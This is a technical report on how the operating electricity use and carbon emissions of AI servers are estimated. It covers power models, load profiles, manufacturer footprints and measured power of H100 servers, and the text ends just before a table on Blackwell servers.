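# Electricity Use and Emissions of AI Servers in Operation: Load, Idle Power and Grid Carbon Intensity

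## What use-phase emissions are and how they are calculated

An AI server is a computer built around accelerators, which are chips specialised for the arithmetic of AI models. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), but there are other kinds, such as Google's tensor processing unit (TPU). The server also contains ordinary processors (CPUs) that send work to the accelerators, along with memory, network cards, fans and power supplies. A typical server has four or eight accelerators. In the newest designs, many servers share the power and cooling of one cabinet, or rack, so it is less clear what counts as a single server. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) counts each node of such a rack as one server, so Nvidia's NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs across 18 nodes, counts as 18 servers with four GPUs each.

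A running server turns nearly all of its electricity into heat and emits no greenhouse gases itself. The emissions come from the power stations that burn coal or gas to supply it, so its footprint depends on how much electricity it uses and how power stations generate it. The usual unit is the gram or kilogram of CO2 equivalent (CO2e), which counts other gases, such as methane, as the amount of CO2 that would cause the same warming.

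A server's use-phase emissions, which many authors call operational emissions, come from the electricity it uses while it is on. Kim, Yoo and Chung (2025), in *Toward Sustainable Generative AI*, separate them from embodied emissions, which come from making, installing and disposing of the hardware. Use-phase emissions continue for as long as the server is on. Most embodied emissions occur before it is first switched on, but analysts often spread them over its working life. *A Checklist to assess the energy and carbon impacts of ML/AI applications* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to divide the embodied total by the expected lifetime and assign each project a share based on the time or the fraction of the machine it used. Embodied carbon then looks like a recurring emission, although switching the server off would not avoid any of it.

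In this report, "use phase" refers to the server, so a server that trains models all year is in its use phase all year. Some writers on AI instead apply the phrase to a model, meaning the period when people send it questions (inference) rather than when developers train it. *From Cradle to Cloud* (2026), a review of 61 works on AI's environmental impact, uses the phrase this way in places.

### Power and energy

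Power is the rate at which a machine uses electricity at a given moment, measured in watts (W) or kilowatts (kW, 1,000 watts). Energy is the amount it uses over a period, measured in kilowatt-hours (kWh). The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Measuring electricity* gives the example of a 40-watt light bulb, which uses 200 watt-hours, or 0.2 kWh, in five hours. A server that draws a steady 1 kW uses 1 kWh every hour, 24 kWh a day and 8,760 kWh in a 365-day year.

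Emissions depend on the energy used, so a figure in watts alone is not enough to calculate them. The capacity announced for a data centre, such as 100 megawatts, is the maximum power the site could supply to its equipment. The electricity it will use in a year depends on how far below that limit it runs.

### The central formula

For one server over its whole service life, the calculation is

$$E = \sum_{y=1}^{L} \frac{\bar{P}_y \times H_y \times \mathrm{PUE}_y \times CI_y}{1000}$$

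| Symbol | Meaning | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| $E$ | Use-phase emissions over the service life | kg CO2e |
| $L$ | Service life | years |
| $\bar{P}_y$ | Average power of the server in year $y$, idle time included | kW |
| $H_y$ | Hours for which the server is on in year $y$ (8,760 if it never goes off) | hours |
| $\mathrm{PUE}_y$ | Power usage effectiveness: the data centre's total electricity divided by the electricity of its computing equipment | none |
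| $CI_y$ | Carbon intensity of the electricity | g CO2e per kWh |

Average power times hours gives the energy that reaches the server. Multiplying by PUE gives the energy the building must draw to supply it, including cooling and power conversion losses. Multiplying by carbon intensity gives emissions in grams, and dividing by 1,000 converts them to kilograms. The formula adds up emissions year by year because load, buildings and power grids all change. If nothing changed, multiplying one year's emissions by the service life in years would give the same total.

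For a machine that draws a steady 1 kW, with a PUE of 1.2 and a carbon intensity of 400 g/kWh (round numbers, for illustration only), one year comes to

1 kW × 8,760 h × 1.2 × 400 g/kWh = 4,204,800 g, or about 4.2 tonnes of CO2e.

Emissions over five such years total about 21 tonnes. Because the formula multiplies its factors, a percentage error in any one of them causes the same percentage error in the result. Errors in the same direction compound, so if average power, PUE and carbon intensity are each 10 per cent too high, the result is 33 per cent too high.

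One simplification in the formula is that multiplying by PUE assigns cooling and conversion losses to each server in proportion to its own power draw. Fan, Weber and Barroso (2007), in *Power Provisioning for a Warehouse-sized Computer*, an early study of power use in Google's data centres, considered this a fair approximation for modern, well-designed buildings, where overhead is a roughly constant proportion of computing power. They added that cooling in older buildings may draw about the same power whatever the heat load. In such a building, PUE rises when the servers are less busy, but a single annual figure does not show this variation.

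In PUE, network switches and storage units outside the server count as computing equipment, so their electricity is in the denominator of the ratio and not in the overhead. An estimate for one server therefore omits this electricity unless the analyst adds a share of it. Smith and colleagues model switches and storage as separate categories.

Carbon intensity changes from hour to hour as power stations start and stop, so an exact calculation would multiply each hour's energy by that hour's intensity and add up the results. A calculation from yearly averages gives the same total if the server's power draw is constant or varies independently of the grid's carbon intensity. It underestimates the emissions of a server that is busiest on evenings when gas plants supply most of the power.

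### A simple model of average power

Of the quantities in the formula, average power is the one that depends most on what the server is doing. The simplest model of it is a straight line:

$$\bar{P} = P_{\text{idle}} + u \times (P_{\text{full}} - P_{\text{idle}})$$

Here $P_{\text{idle}}$ is the power the server draws when it is on and ready but doing no useful work, and $P_{\text{full}}$ is its power at full load, both in kilowatts. Utilisation, $u$, is the average computing load as a share of the maximum, from 0 to 1.

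Idle power is well above zero because much of the server stays powered between jobs. *Grid Integration of Gigawatt-Scale AI Data Centers under Connect-and-Manage* (2026) excludes complete shutdown from its model on the grounds that the voltage regulators, high-bandwidth memory and interconnects of a modern GPU cluster remain powered at all times.

*Do Bio-Inspired Algorithms Save Energy in Data Centres?* (2026) calls the straight line the standard form and applies it to a conventional server, the Dell PowerEdge R740. It takes the server's maximum power as 600 W and its idle power as half that. At 40 per cent utilisation, average power is then 300 + 0.4 × 300 = 420 W, which is 70 per cent of the maximum.

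If power rises in a straight line with load, the energy a server uses over a given period depends only on its average load. A server that runs at half load all day uses the same energy as one that runs at full load for twelve hours and idles for twelve. Smith and colleagues can therefore write the model as a weighted average, full-load power times $u$ plus idle power times $(1-u)$, which is the same equation rearranged. They can also treat $u$ in one place as a level of load and in another as the fraction of time spent working. If the true relation between load and power is a curve, these simplifications fail and energy use also depends on how the load varies over time. Researchers have tested this possibility on real machines.

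Even if power rises in a straight line with utilisation, the average utilisation must be weighted by time. The simulator in *Do Bio-Inspired Algorithms Save Energy in Data Centres?* recorded an idle machine at every tick of its clock but a busy one at most once per second. A plain mean of those readings gave idle moments too much weight and understated utilisation. Monitoring software that samples busy and idle machines at different rates would produce the same error.

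The model dates from a time when the CPU dominated a server's power. Fan and colleagues used CPU utilisation as their only measure of a server's load, and fitted a curve as well as the straight line. For AI servers, Su, Du and Wang (2026), in *Grid Demand Flexibility Assessment of AI Data Centers*, start from idle power and add separate terms for the CPUs, the GPUs and the memory, each equal to the component's rated power times its utilisation. Their model is meant to estimate electrical demand well enough for planning, not to describe the hardware accurately.

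The effects of idle and full-load power on average power depend on utilisation. An extra 100 W of idle power raises average power by 100 × (1 − $u$) watts, which is 80 W at a utilisation of 20 per cent but only 20 W at 80 per cent. Idle power therefore matters much less for busy servers than for lightly used ones. An error in full-load power has a larger effect at higher utilisation.

### Who makes these estimates, and why

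Manufacturers publish carbon footprints for individual products, mainly so that customers can compare them and fill in their own emissions accounts. These footprints may not include the use phase. For example, *From Cradle to Cloud* cites an Nvidia footprint for a board of H100 GPUs that is "cradle-to-gate", meaning it stops when the product leaves the factory. A manufacturer that includes the use phase has to assume a load, a location and a service life, because it cannot know where or how hard a buyer will run the machine.

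Data-centre operators compile annual emissions inventories for the whole company. Most follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, an accounting standard that sorts emissions into Scope 1 (fuel the company burns itself), Scope 2 (electricity and heat it buys) and Scope 3 (everything else in its supply chain). Equinix, which runs about 270 data centres, follows the protocol and uses both location-based emission factors, which reflect the local grid, and market-based factors, which reflect the electricity the company has contracted for. Operators have less to estimate than manufacturers because they meter their electricity. The metered total already includes idle hours and cooling, so they only have to choose the carbon intensity. BSI's *Information technology data centres key performance indicators carbon usage effectiveness (CUE)* defines an indicator of a data centre's use-phase CO2 emissions that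 can be used to compare sites.

Companies that rent computing or buy AI services also need emissions figures, but they usually can't measure the electricity they use. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026) gives them a method based on tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. The method multiplies the number of tokens by an assumed energy per token, with different values for reading and writing, and then applies PUE and carbon intensity as usual. The same kilowatt-hour can appear in both the operator's Scope 2 and the customer's Scope 3. Both entries are correct, but adding the two inventories together would count it twice.

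Researchers mostly estimate the emissions of a particular task, such as training one model or answering one question. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) describes the usual approach to training as a sort of reverse engineering, because developers seldom publish the power their GPUs drew. Researchers multiply the number of GPU-hours by the power of one GPU, by PUE and by the carbon intensity of the grid. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) instead uses direct measurements of each GPU's power, taken several times a second or faster. It multiplies them by 1.74 to cover the rest of the server and other computing equipment, by a PUE of 1.2, and by 0.332 kg of CO2 per kWh. On these assumptions, GPUs that together draw 1 kW cause about 0.69 kg of CO2 an hour.

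The number of hours a use-phase footprint covers depends on whether it is calculated for a task or for a server. If a server trains a model for 6,000 hours and is idle for the other 2,760 hours of the year, the training run's footprint covers 6,000 hours and the server's covers all 8,760. Unless someone assigns the idle time to a task, the footprints of all the tasks will add up to less than the footprint of the server.

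National forecasts help governments and grid planners judge how much electricity data centres will need. Smith and colleagues, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, calculate electricity use by multiplying the number of servers of each type in the United States by average power, by the 8,760 hours in a year and by PUE. They do not convert the result to carbon emissions. They estimate the number of servers from shipments, adding each year's deliveries and removing machines that have reached the end of an assumed service life. A longer assumed life therefore means more machines running in any given year, whereas in a footprint for one machine it means more years of emissions.

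### Where the estimates part ways

*Breaking the ICE* (2025), which estimates the emissions of language models in use, calls the product of hardware, power, running time, PUE and carbon intensity a standard formulation, and each of the estimates above uses all or part of it. Kim and colleagues say that the multiplication looks simple, but the result depends on the analyst's choice of boundary, power measurement method and data.

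For the power term in the formula, *Breaking the ICE* uses thermal design power, the heat that a chip's cooling must be able to remove, while *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* uses readings from the GPUs themselves. Kim and colleagues point out that what a measurement covers depends on where it is taken, since software readings cover individual chips, a rack meter covers everything plugged into the rack, and the building's main meter also covers cooling. According to *From Cradle to Cloud*, many papers on training give only a running time and the name of the hardware, without stating the carbon intensity they used or whether their figure includes CPUs, memory and cooling.

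Smith and colleagues use the same equations in all their scenarios for the United States and vary only four inputs: how many accelerators manufacturers ship, how many years the machines stay in service, how much power they draw when idle and how heavily their owners use them.

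## Load profiles: how long a server runs at each level of load

Smith and colleagues use a single average for server load. Manufacturers often use a more detailed load profile, which lists the share of time a server spends at each load level. They use it in life-cycle assessments (LCAs), which are standardised counts of a product's environmental impacts from raw material to disposal.

To get a year's electricity use, the analyst finds the server's power at each level, multiplies it by the hours spent there, and adds up the results. Average power is then

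$$\bar{P} = \sum_i t_i \times P_i$$

where $t_i$ is the share of time at level $i$ and $P_i$ is the power at that level. The shares add up to 1. If the profile has only two levels, full load and idle, this is the straight-line model again. Extra levels matter when power rises unevenly with load.

### The Dell R740 study

*Life Cycle Assessment of Dell R740* (Busa and Hegeman, 2019), which Dell commissioned, gives every number in such a calculation. The R740 is a general-purpose server. The study lists AI and machine learning among the jobs it can handle, but the configuration assessed has two 140 W Intel CPUs and no accelerators, so the study is a better guide to the method than to the electricity use of an AI server.

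Dell supplied figures for power draw at four levels of CPU load and two profiles of the share of time a server spends at each level. The "light-medium" profile is the baseline, and the "heavy" profile is a sensitivity check.

| Load level | Power (W) | Time, light-medium | kWh a year | Time, heavy | kWh a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 510 | 10% | 447 | 15% | 670 |
| Half | 369 | 35% | 1,131 | 55% | 1,778 |
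| One-tenth | 261 | 30% | 686 | 20% | 457 |
| Idle | 201 | 25% | 440 | 10% | 176 |
| Total | | | 2,704 | | 3,081 |

These totals correspond to an average power of 309 W and 352 W for a server that is on all year. Under the light-medium profile, the server uses almost as much electricity in its idle hours as in its hours at full load.

Average load is 30.5 per cent in the light-medium profile (0.10 × 100 + 0.35 × 50 + 0.30 × 10) and 44.5 per cent in the heavy one. The server does about 46 per cent more work under the heavy profile but uses only 14 per cent more electricity, because it draws at least 201 W all year, whatever its load.

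Busa and Hegeman estimate that a server running on European electricity emits 4,525 kg CO2e over four years of use under the light-medium profile and 5,156 kg, or 14 per cent more, under the heavy one. Moving the server to the United States while keeping the light-medium profile raises emissions to 6,667 kg. That is a 47 per cent increase, about three times the increase from switching to the heavy profile in Europe.

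The time shares are the weakest part of the calculation. Busa and Hegeman report that Dell considers the light-medium profile typical of the R740, but they give no monitoring data or customer survey to support this. They also leave out air conditioning, so the 2,704 kWh covers only the server. With a PUE of 1.2, the building would draw about 3,245 kWh to run it.

### Testing the straight line

Dell's four power levels make it possible to check the two-state shortcut. With 201 W at idle, 510 W at full load and an average load of 30.5 per cent, the straight line gives

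201 + 0.305 × (510 − 201) = 295 W

The full profile gives 309 W, so the shortcut is about 4 per cent too low. Most of the gap comes from the hours at one-tenth load, where the line gives 232 W and Dell's figure is 261 W. At half load, the line is only about 14 W too low. The gap is similar for the heavy profile, where the line gives 339 W and the full profile gives 352 W.

An error of 4 per cent is small compared with the other uncertainties in a footprint, but the straight-line shortcut is less accurate for some later machines. Dell's 2021 *Life Cycle Assessment* of four servers with AMD processors reuses the R740's time shares with new power figures. For these servers, the straight line underestimates average power under the light-medium profile by roughly 8 to 18 per cent. The error is largest for the R6525, for which the straight line gives 227 W instead of the profile's 275 W.

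Some of that gap may come from how Dell obtained its power figures. It used the Server Efficiency Rating Tool (SERT), a suite of small test programs that exercise the CPU, memory and storage at set levels. For half load and full load, Dell took a geometric mean of the power readings, weighting the CPU tests at 65 per cent, the memory tests at 30 per cent and the storage tests at 5 per cent. Its figure for one-tenth load comes from a single test program running at 12.5 per cent. The points on the curve therefore describe different kinds of work, and the figure for one-tenth load is probably a little too high.

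A cleaner test runs one benchmark on one machine at many load levels, as in SPEC's *Dell Inc. PowerEdge R740* (2017). SPEC, the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation, publishes computer benchmarks. Dell ran the test itself in Texas, using a power analyser with a stated uncertainty of 0.5 per cent or less. The table compares the power readings with a straight line drawn from idle to full load.

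| Load | Measured power (W) | Straight line (W) | Error of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 457 | 457 | 0 |
| 90% | 408 | 417 | +2% |
| 80% | 344 | 376 | +9% |
| 70% | 292 | 336 | +15% |
| 60% | 255 | 295 | +16% |
| 50% | 224 | 255 | +14% |
| 40% | 195 | 214 | +10% |
| 30% | 170 | 174 | +2% |
| 20% | 147 | 133 | −9% |
| 10% | 129 | 93 | −28% |
| Idle | 52.3 | 52.3 | 0 |

Power more than doubles between idle and one-tenth load. This increase is almost a fifth of the difference between idle and full power, probably because idle processors can enter sleep states that even a little steady work prevents. Power then rises slowly up to about half load and much faster above it. A straight line from idle to full power therefore underestimates the power of a lightly loaded server and overestimates that of a moderately busy one.

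The error in average power depends on the load profile. With Dell's light-medium time shares, the line's errors happen to cancel almost exactly, and both methods give an average of 176 W. With the heavy shares, the line gives 232 W and the measured curve 223 W, so the line is 4 per cent too high. It was 4 per cent too low with the life-cycle study's own power figures.

The error can be larger when the load is steady. On SPEC's readings, a server that runs at half load all day draws 224 W. A server that spends half the day at full load and the other half idle has the same average load but averages 255 W, 14 per cent more. The effect reverses at low loads, where a server running steadily at one-tenth load draws 129 W, while one that runs at full load for a tenth of the time and idles for the rest averages 93 W.

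### One model, several yearly totals

The two sets of R740 power figures differ by much more than the error in the straight-line approximation. Combining Dell's light-medium time shares with the power levels in the SPEC test gives about 1,541 kWh a year, 43 per cent below the 2,704 kWh in the life-cycle study.

Dell's shorter estimate for the same model, *PowerEdge R740* (2019), gives a yearly consumption of 1,760.3 kWh for the best-selling configuration. This averages 201 W, which happens to be the idle power of the machine in the full study. At a load of 30.5 per cent, the power figures that *Do Bio-Inspired Algorithms Save Energy in Data Centres?* assumes for an R740 would give about 3,430 kWh a year.

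Differences in hardware probably explain much of this spread. The machine in the full study has 384 GB of memory and nine solid-state drives, while the one in the shorter estimate has 32 GB and three hard disks. The SPEC benchmark scores servers on operations per watt, so manufacturers have good reason to submit a minimal configuration. The highest of these yearly totals for an R740 is more than double the lowest, while switching from the light-medium to the heavy load profile adds only 14 per cent. An analyst who uses a manufacturer's load profile therefore also needs power figures for the right configuration.

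### The R760 study

Dell published a summary of an LCA for a newer general-purpose server, the R760, in September 2025. Over four years, the server uses 7,892.8 kWh (an average of about 225 W) under a light-medium workload and 9,630.7 kWh (about 275 W) under a heavy one.

Two of the percentages in the summary don't match its totals. It says the heavier workload uses 18 per cent more electricity, but the rise from 7,892.8 to 9,630.7 kWh is 22 per cent. The 18 per cent is the difference divided by the larger total, so it shows how much electricity a customer would save by moving from the heavy workload to the light one. The summary also puts life-cycle emissions in the United States 33 per cent above those in the European Union, but its totals of 4,177.4 kg and 2,896.0 kg CO2e give a difference of 44 per cent. Dividing by the larger total does not explain this error, since it gives 31 per cent.

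The summary gives neither the share of time nor the power at each load level, so readers can't recalculate the total for a different pattern of use. If Dell kept the R740's time shares, the larger gap between the two workloads (22 per cent, against 14 for the R740) would mean the R760's power varies more with load.

### Who should supply the profile

Dell assumes a profile with several load levels. In its May 2024 footprint for the Power S1012 server, IBM instead assumes that the machine runs at 30 per cent utilisation every hour of the day for five years. This is almost the same as the average load in Dell's light-medium profile. On the SPEC curve for the R740, a server would draw 170 W running steadily at 30 per cent and an average of 176 W under Dell's profile.

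NVIDIA, which designs the GPUs in most AI servers, doesn't assume a load profile in its product footprints. In its *Product Carbon Footprint (PCF) Summary for HGX H100*, which covers a board with eight GPUs, NVIDIA says it deliberately leaves out the use phase and disposal because those emissions vary with customer usage. It gives the same reason in its July 2025 summary for the HGX B200, the next generation of the board.

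There is a reasonable case for leaving out the use phase, because NVIDIA sells the board to companies that build it into many different servers. According to NVIDIA's summary for the B200, buyers can add air or liquid cooling and other server components, so NVIDIA does not know how much power the finished server will draw. A published total would depend mostly on guesses about other people's decisions, and readers might mistake it for a property of the board. IBM also says that uncertainty in the use phase depends heavily on the expected use profile and the customer's electricity grid.

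The argument for assuming a load profile is that the use phase is usually too large to omit. It accounts for about 87 to 91 per cent of life-cycle emissions in Dell's R760 study and 70 to 85 per cent in IBM's footprint for the S1012. A customer who sees only the manufacturing figure could conclude that the hardware matters more than the electricity. Many customers also have no measurements, especially before they buy, so a rough profile is more useful to them than none. However, a default profile can stay in use after the evidence for it no longer applies. Dell applied the time shares it gave for the R740 in 2019 to four different servers in 2021.

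NVIDIA makes some assumptions about use in a post comparing its two boards, where it divides each board's manufacturing emissions by the number of calculations the board performs over its lifetime. That number depends on the board's service life and level of use. The post states neither, but working back from its figures gives the equivalent of about four years of non-stop running at the highest 16-bit speed on the data sheets. A board that sat idle for part of those four years, or ran below its maximum speed, would have higher manufacturing emissions per calculation. The post also estimates operational emissions per million tokens for one language model, which requires no load profile.

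The best compromise is probably to publish the power at each load level together with the assumed hours, as the R740 study does. Customers with monitoring data can put in their own hours, and everyone else can use the assumed ones. IBM partly does this by recommending that clients adapt the use-phase figure to their own data centres and by offering an online tool that estimates the power of a particular configuration. Dell notes reproduced in Icecat's *1U server that’s purpose-built for scale-out solutions* describe another option, a report whose total excludes the use phase, for customers who calculate it their own way.

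### What PAIA and the product rules require

Many of these footprints come from the Product Attribute to Impact Algorithm (PAIA), which estimates a footprint from a short list of attributes, such as a product's weight and the size of its components. According to PAIA's own account, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed it with companies including Cisco, Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, IBM and Lenovo because a full LCA can take so long that the product is out of date before the assessment is finished.

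PAIA leaves the load profile to its users, who enter the product's yearly energy consumption themselves. According to Dell's *Understanding the uses and limitations of PAIA, a streamlined LCA methodology* (2026), Dell calculates this number for servers with its own Enterprise Infrastructure Planning Tool, using the best-selling configuration. IBM calculates it with its Systems Energy Estimator, at the constant 30 per cent load. Two companies can therefore use PAIA with different assumptions about normal use, which is one reason Dell advises against comparing results between manufacturers.

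PAIA users must include the use phase in some form. NetApp (2022), a maker of storage systems, quotes the membership agreement, under which PAIA is suitable only for assessments from raw material to disposal. The agreement rules out footprints that stop at the factory gate or cover single components, so a member could not properly use PAIA to produce the kind of figure that NVIDIA publishes for its boards. Members must also state the uncertainty of any result they publish, and that uncertainty can be very large. Dell's short R740 estimate is 8,640 kg CO2e with a standard deviation of 8,480 kg.

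Official schemes give more detail on how to test a server than on how long it runs at each load level. Dell's 2021 study lists three that use SERT: version 3.0 of the American ENERGY STAR label for servers, the European Union's ecodesign rules known as Lot 9, and the international standard ISO/IEC 21836. SERT measures power and performance at several load levels and combines them into an efficiency score. The score does not measure yearly energy use, and Dell had to take the share of time spent at each load level from elsewhere.

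Dell commissioned its R740 and R760 assessments partly to meet the requirements of EPEAT, a sustainability label for electronics. PAIA says its method can also meet EPEAT's reporting requirements, although a PAIA user enters one yearly figure and a full LCA may use four load levels. The method for laptops and desktops is more uniform. For most of those it sells to businesses, Dell uses ENERGY STAR's procedure for calculating typical energy consumption. The R740 study also calls its formula "Typical Energy Consumption", but the hours in it come from Dell. Servers may get common rules later, since PAIA's goals include product category rules, which are shared assumptions for assessing one type of product.

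### Servers with eight GPUs

No manufacturer appears to have published a load profile for an eight-GPU server. Dell supplies server footprints on request, but the list of available reports in its *Product Carbon Footprints* omits the XE series, which includes its eight-GPU machines. NVIDIA gives a single "typical" power of 5,600 W for the H100 board, without figures for idle or partial load or the hours spent at each level. If it drew 5,600 W all year, the board alone would use about 49,000 kWh, 18 times as much as the R740 in the full study.

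Dell's time shares are a poor substitute for data on AI servers because they describe a general-purpose machine with an average load of about 30 per cent. The R740 study gives no evidence that AI servers follow the same pattern. The time shares also define load by how busy the CPUs are, but GPUs do most of the computing in an AI server, so its CPUs can be lightly loaded while the whole machine is close to its maximum power.

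A usable profile would need power readings for the whole server at several levels of GPU load, and records of how long real machines spend at each level. It would also have to specify the type of work, because two jobs can keep a GPU equally busy by the usual software measure and still draw different amounts of power. Until someone publishes such a profile, estimates for AI servers have to rely on the two-state model or on direct measurements of particular jobs. The SPEC results show that a straight line can be wrong by more than a quarter at a single load level, but they come from a server without GPUs, so they don't establish the size or direction of the error for an AI server.

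## Rated power, measured power and cooling overhead

An analyst without a load profile for an AI server usually starts from a single power figure. Four such figures are in common use, but only one belongs in the formula for use-phase emissions.

Thermal design power (TDP), the heat a chip's cooling must be able to remove, is 700 W for Nvidia's H100 GPU and 1,000 W for the newer B200. A server's rated power is the maximum draw listed on the manufacturer's specification sheet. According to Smith and colleagues, it is generally the sum of its components' TDPs. Peak power is the highest draw measured during a real job. Average power over a year also includes light use and idle hours, and is the figure to use in the formula.

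The table below shows how far apart these figures can be for a server with eight H100s. The peak comes from a run that trained a version of Meta's Llama 2 13B language model on such a server at Brookhaven National Laboratory, reported in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024). *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) gives the average for the same run.

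| Figure | Power | Electricity at that power all year |
|---|---|---|
| TDP of the eight GPUs together | 5.6 kW | 49,100 kWh |
| Rated power of the server | 10.2 kW | 89,400 kWh |
| Peak while training Llama 2 13B | 8.42 kW | 73,800 kWh |
| Average while training Llama 2 13B | 7.79 kW | 68,200 kWh |
| Modelled yearly average for eight-GPU servers in the US, 2026 | just over 4 kW | about 35,000 kWh |

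The last row is from Smith and colleagues' national model. It covers a mix of hardware generations and depends on their assumptions about idle power and utilisation, so it is not a measurement of this server. Even during the training run, the server's rated power was 31 per cent above its average power.

### What each meter covers

Power is easiest to read from sensors on the chips. Nvidia's management software, NVML, reports the power of each GPU, and similar software from Intel covers CPUs. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites an error of about ±5 per cent for the GPU readings. A bigger problem than this error is that GPU sensors do not measure the power drawn by the rest of the server.

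Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, measured how much of a server's energy use GPU sensors miss. Their server had two of Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs and drew 1,406 W on average while an AI agent worked on coding tasks. The GPUs used 785 W, the CPUs 333 W and the memory 14 W. The remaining 274 W went to fans (about 133 W), power conversion losses and smaller parts. Across three types of work, the GPU sensors missed 41 to 45 per cent of the server's energy. That share could be smaller in an eight-GPU server, which usually has fewer CPUs per GPU.

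Sensors in the server's power supply, or in the small controller that monitors its hardware, measure the power used by everything inside the case, but they can be biased. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta site with about 83,000 Nvidia GB200 GPUs. The team compared power-supply readings with those from an oscilloscope on a rack's input and from sensors on the electrical panels that feed several racks. The power supplies consistently read too high. Using the 70th percentile of each minute's readings, instead of the maximum, brought the totals close to those from the panels.

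A rack meter's reading may include power used by network switches or cooling units as well as servers. Latif and colleagues measured power at the rack's power strips, and a separate strip fed the heat exchanger in the rack's rear door. At Meta, the electrical panels feed racks of cooling equipment as well as servers, so a panel reading can include some cooling power. A building's main meter cannot show how much electricity any one server used.

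A meter that averages over five minutes can miss short peaks but still give an accurate energy total. Peaks from different studies are therefore hard to compare, while averages depend less on the sampling rate.

### Eight H100s in training

Latif and colleagues measured three training jobs and a stress test that loaded the GPUs and CPUs as heavily as possible. ResNet is an image classifier, and its batch size is the number of images the server processes before each model update. GPU utilisation here is the GPU software's reading of how busy the chips are, which does not show how close they are to their maximum computing speed.

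| Job | GPU utilisation | Median power | Peak power | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, batch of 512 | 36% | 4.68 kW | 5.02 kW | 123 kWh |
| ResNet, batch of 4,096 | 77% | 6.26 kW | 6.48 kW | 30 kWh |
| Llama 2 13B | 93% | 7.92 kW | 8.42 kW | 62 kWh |
| Stress test | 100% | 8.43 kW | 8.48 kW | 10.5 kWh |

Even the stress test reached only 83 per cent of the 10.2 kW rating. A high rating makes sense because it has to cover every component running at its maximum at once, and it protects the buyer from overloading a circuit. Latif and colleagues point out that Brookhaven's racks, which each hold five of these servers and have a 70 kW supply, could take a sixth server without losing their intended safety margin.

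The two ResNet jobs show that power draw alone is a poor guide to the energy a task needs. With the larger batch, the server drew more power but finished the same 200 passes through the data in about five hours instead of 27, and used a quarter of the energy. If the server is on all year, this reduces its yearly electricity use only if it sits idle during the hours saved. If another job fills those hours, yearly use goes up.

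Median power is also a risky substitute for the average. Newkirk and colleagues give an average of 5.76 kW for the large-batch ResNet job, so using the median of 6.26 kW would overstate its energy use by 9 per cent. For Llama 2, the median and average differ by less than 2 per cent.

Newkirk and colleagues combined the three Brookhaven jobs with six that the cloud company Sustainable Metal Cloud had submitted to the MLPerf benchmark. These ran on one, eight or 64 servers of the same type. Average power per server ranged from 4.6 to 7.79 kW, or 45 to 76 per cent of the rating. The highest peak was 8.76 kW, in a Llama 2 70B job on 64 servers that averaged only 5.91 kW. That job lasted about two minutes, and startup probably took up much of that time.

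They then fitted a curve that predicts a server's average power from the amount of computing in each training step:

$$\hat{P} = P_{\text{idle}} + \beta \, \frac{\log x}{\alpha + \log x}$$

Here $x$ is the number of arithmetic operations per server in one step, $\beta$ is the most that computing can add to idle power, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly power approaches that limit. Power rises steeply with $x$ at first and then levels off. A version with separate values of $\beta$ for language models and image classifiers had an average error of 11.4 per cent, compared with 27 to 37 per cent for estimates from TDP. The curve describes well-tuned jobs, because Newkirk and colleagues left the small-batch ResNet job out of the final fit. In that job the GPUs probably spent much of their time waiting for data.

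### Air cooling, liquid cooling and chip TDP

Latif, Shafique and colleagues (2025), in *Cooling Matters*, ran eight training jobs on two servers with eight H100s each, one cooled by air and the other mainly by liquid. The air-cooled server averaged 6.2 kW and the liquid-cooled one 5.2 kW. Most of the difference was outside the GPUs. When training Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the GPUs drew 3,653 W in the air-cooled server and 3,505 W in the liquid-cooled one, while the servers drew 6,193 W and 4,975 W in total. The air-cooled server had eight fans instead of four, and they had to work harder. The servers also had different CPUs, so fans may not explain the whole gap.

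GPU utilisation in the Llama job was about 95 per cent on both servers, but the GPUs drew only 63 to 65 per cent of their combined TDP, which shows that a GPU can be busy nearly all the time while drawing well below its power limit.

These results help explain why estimates based on chip TDP can be too high or too low. *Breaking the ICE*, like many other estimates, multiplies the GPUs' TDP by running time. This overstates the GPUs' power draw but leaves out the rest of the server, so the two errors partly cancel. For eight H100s, the combined TDP is 5.6 kW, which is 10 per cent below the air-cooled server's power in the Llama 3.1 job, 13 per cent above the liquid-cooled server's, and 28 per cent below the average in the earlier Llama 2 run.

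A multiplier on measured GPU power works better, but the right value depends on the machine. In the Llama 3.1 job, total power was 1.70 times GPU power with air cooling and 1.42 times with liquid cooling. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* uses 1.74, which is also meant to cover computing equipment outside the server. In the study by Luo and colleagues, the two-GPU server alone drew 1.79 times its GPU power during agent work.

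### Inference and Blackwell-generation systems

Whole-server measurements of eight-GPU machines during inference are much harder to find. *The 1/W Law* (2026) gives a figure of about 600 W, or 86 per cent of TDP, for an H100 chip alone when it is handling many requests at once. Eight would draw 4.8 kW. Adding the 2.5 kW that the rest of the air-cooled server drew in the Llama 3.1 job gives about 7.4 kW, or 72 per cent of the server's rating. This rough estimate suggests that a server busy with inference can draw about as much power as one in training.

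Luo and colleagues measured the power of a whole two-GPU server during inference. As the load rose from one request per second to 16, the server's power rose only from 1,185 W to 1,375 W, while its text output nearly quadrupled. Both power readings were below the 1,860 W combined TDP of its GPUs and CPUs alone.

The difference between training and inference is clearer in large groups of servers. Vercellino and colleagues cite a study of cloud data centres by Patel and colleagues, which found that peak power was about 3 per cent below the limit in training and 21 per cent below it in inference. Thousands of GPUs work in step during training and reach their peaks together, whereas inference servers answer separate requests, so their peaks are spread out. The 3 per cent figure describes peaks, so it is compatible with the lower averages for H100 servers.

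*Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (Zand, Nguyen and Runesha, 2026) measured GPU power on eight-GPU Nvidia Blackwell servers running image models. The table gives average power as a share of TDP, which is 1,000 W for the B200 and 1,100 W for the B300.

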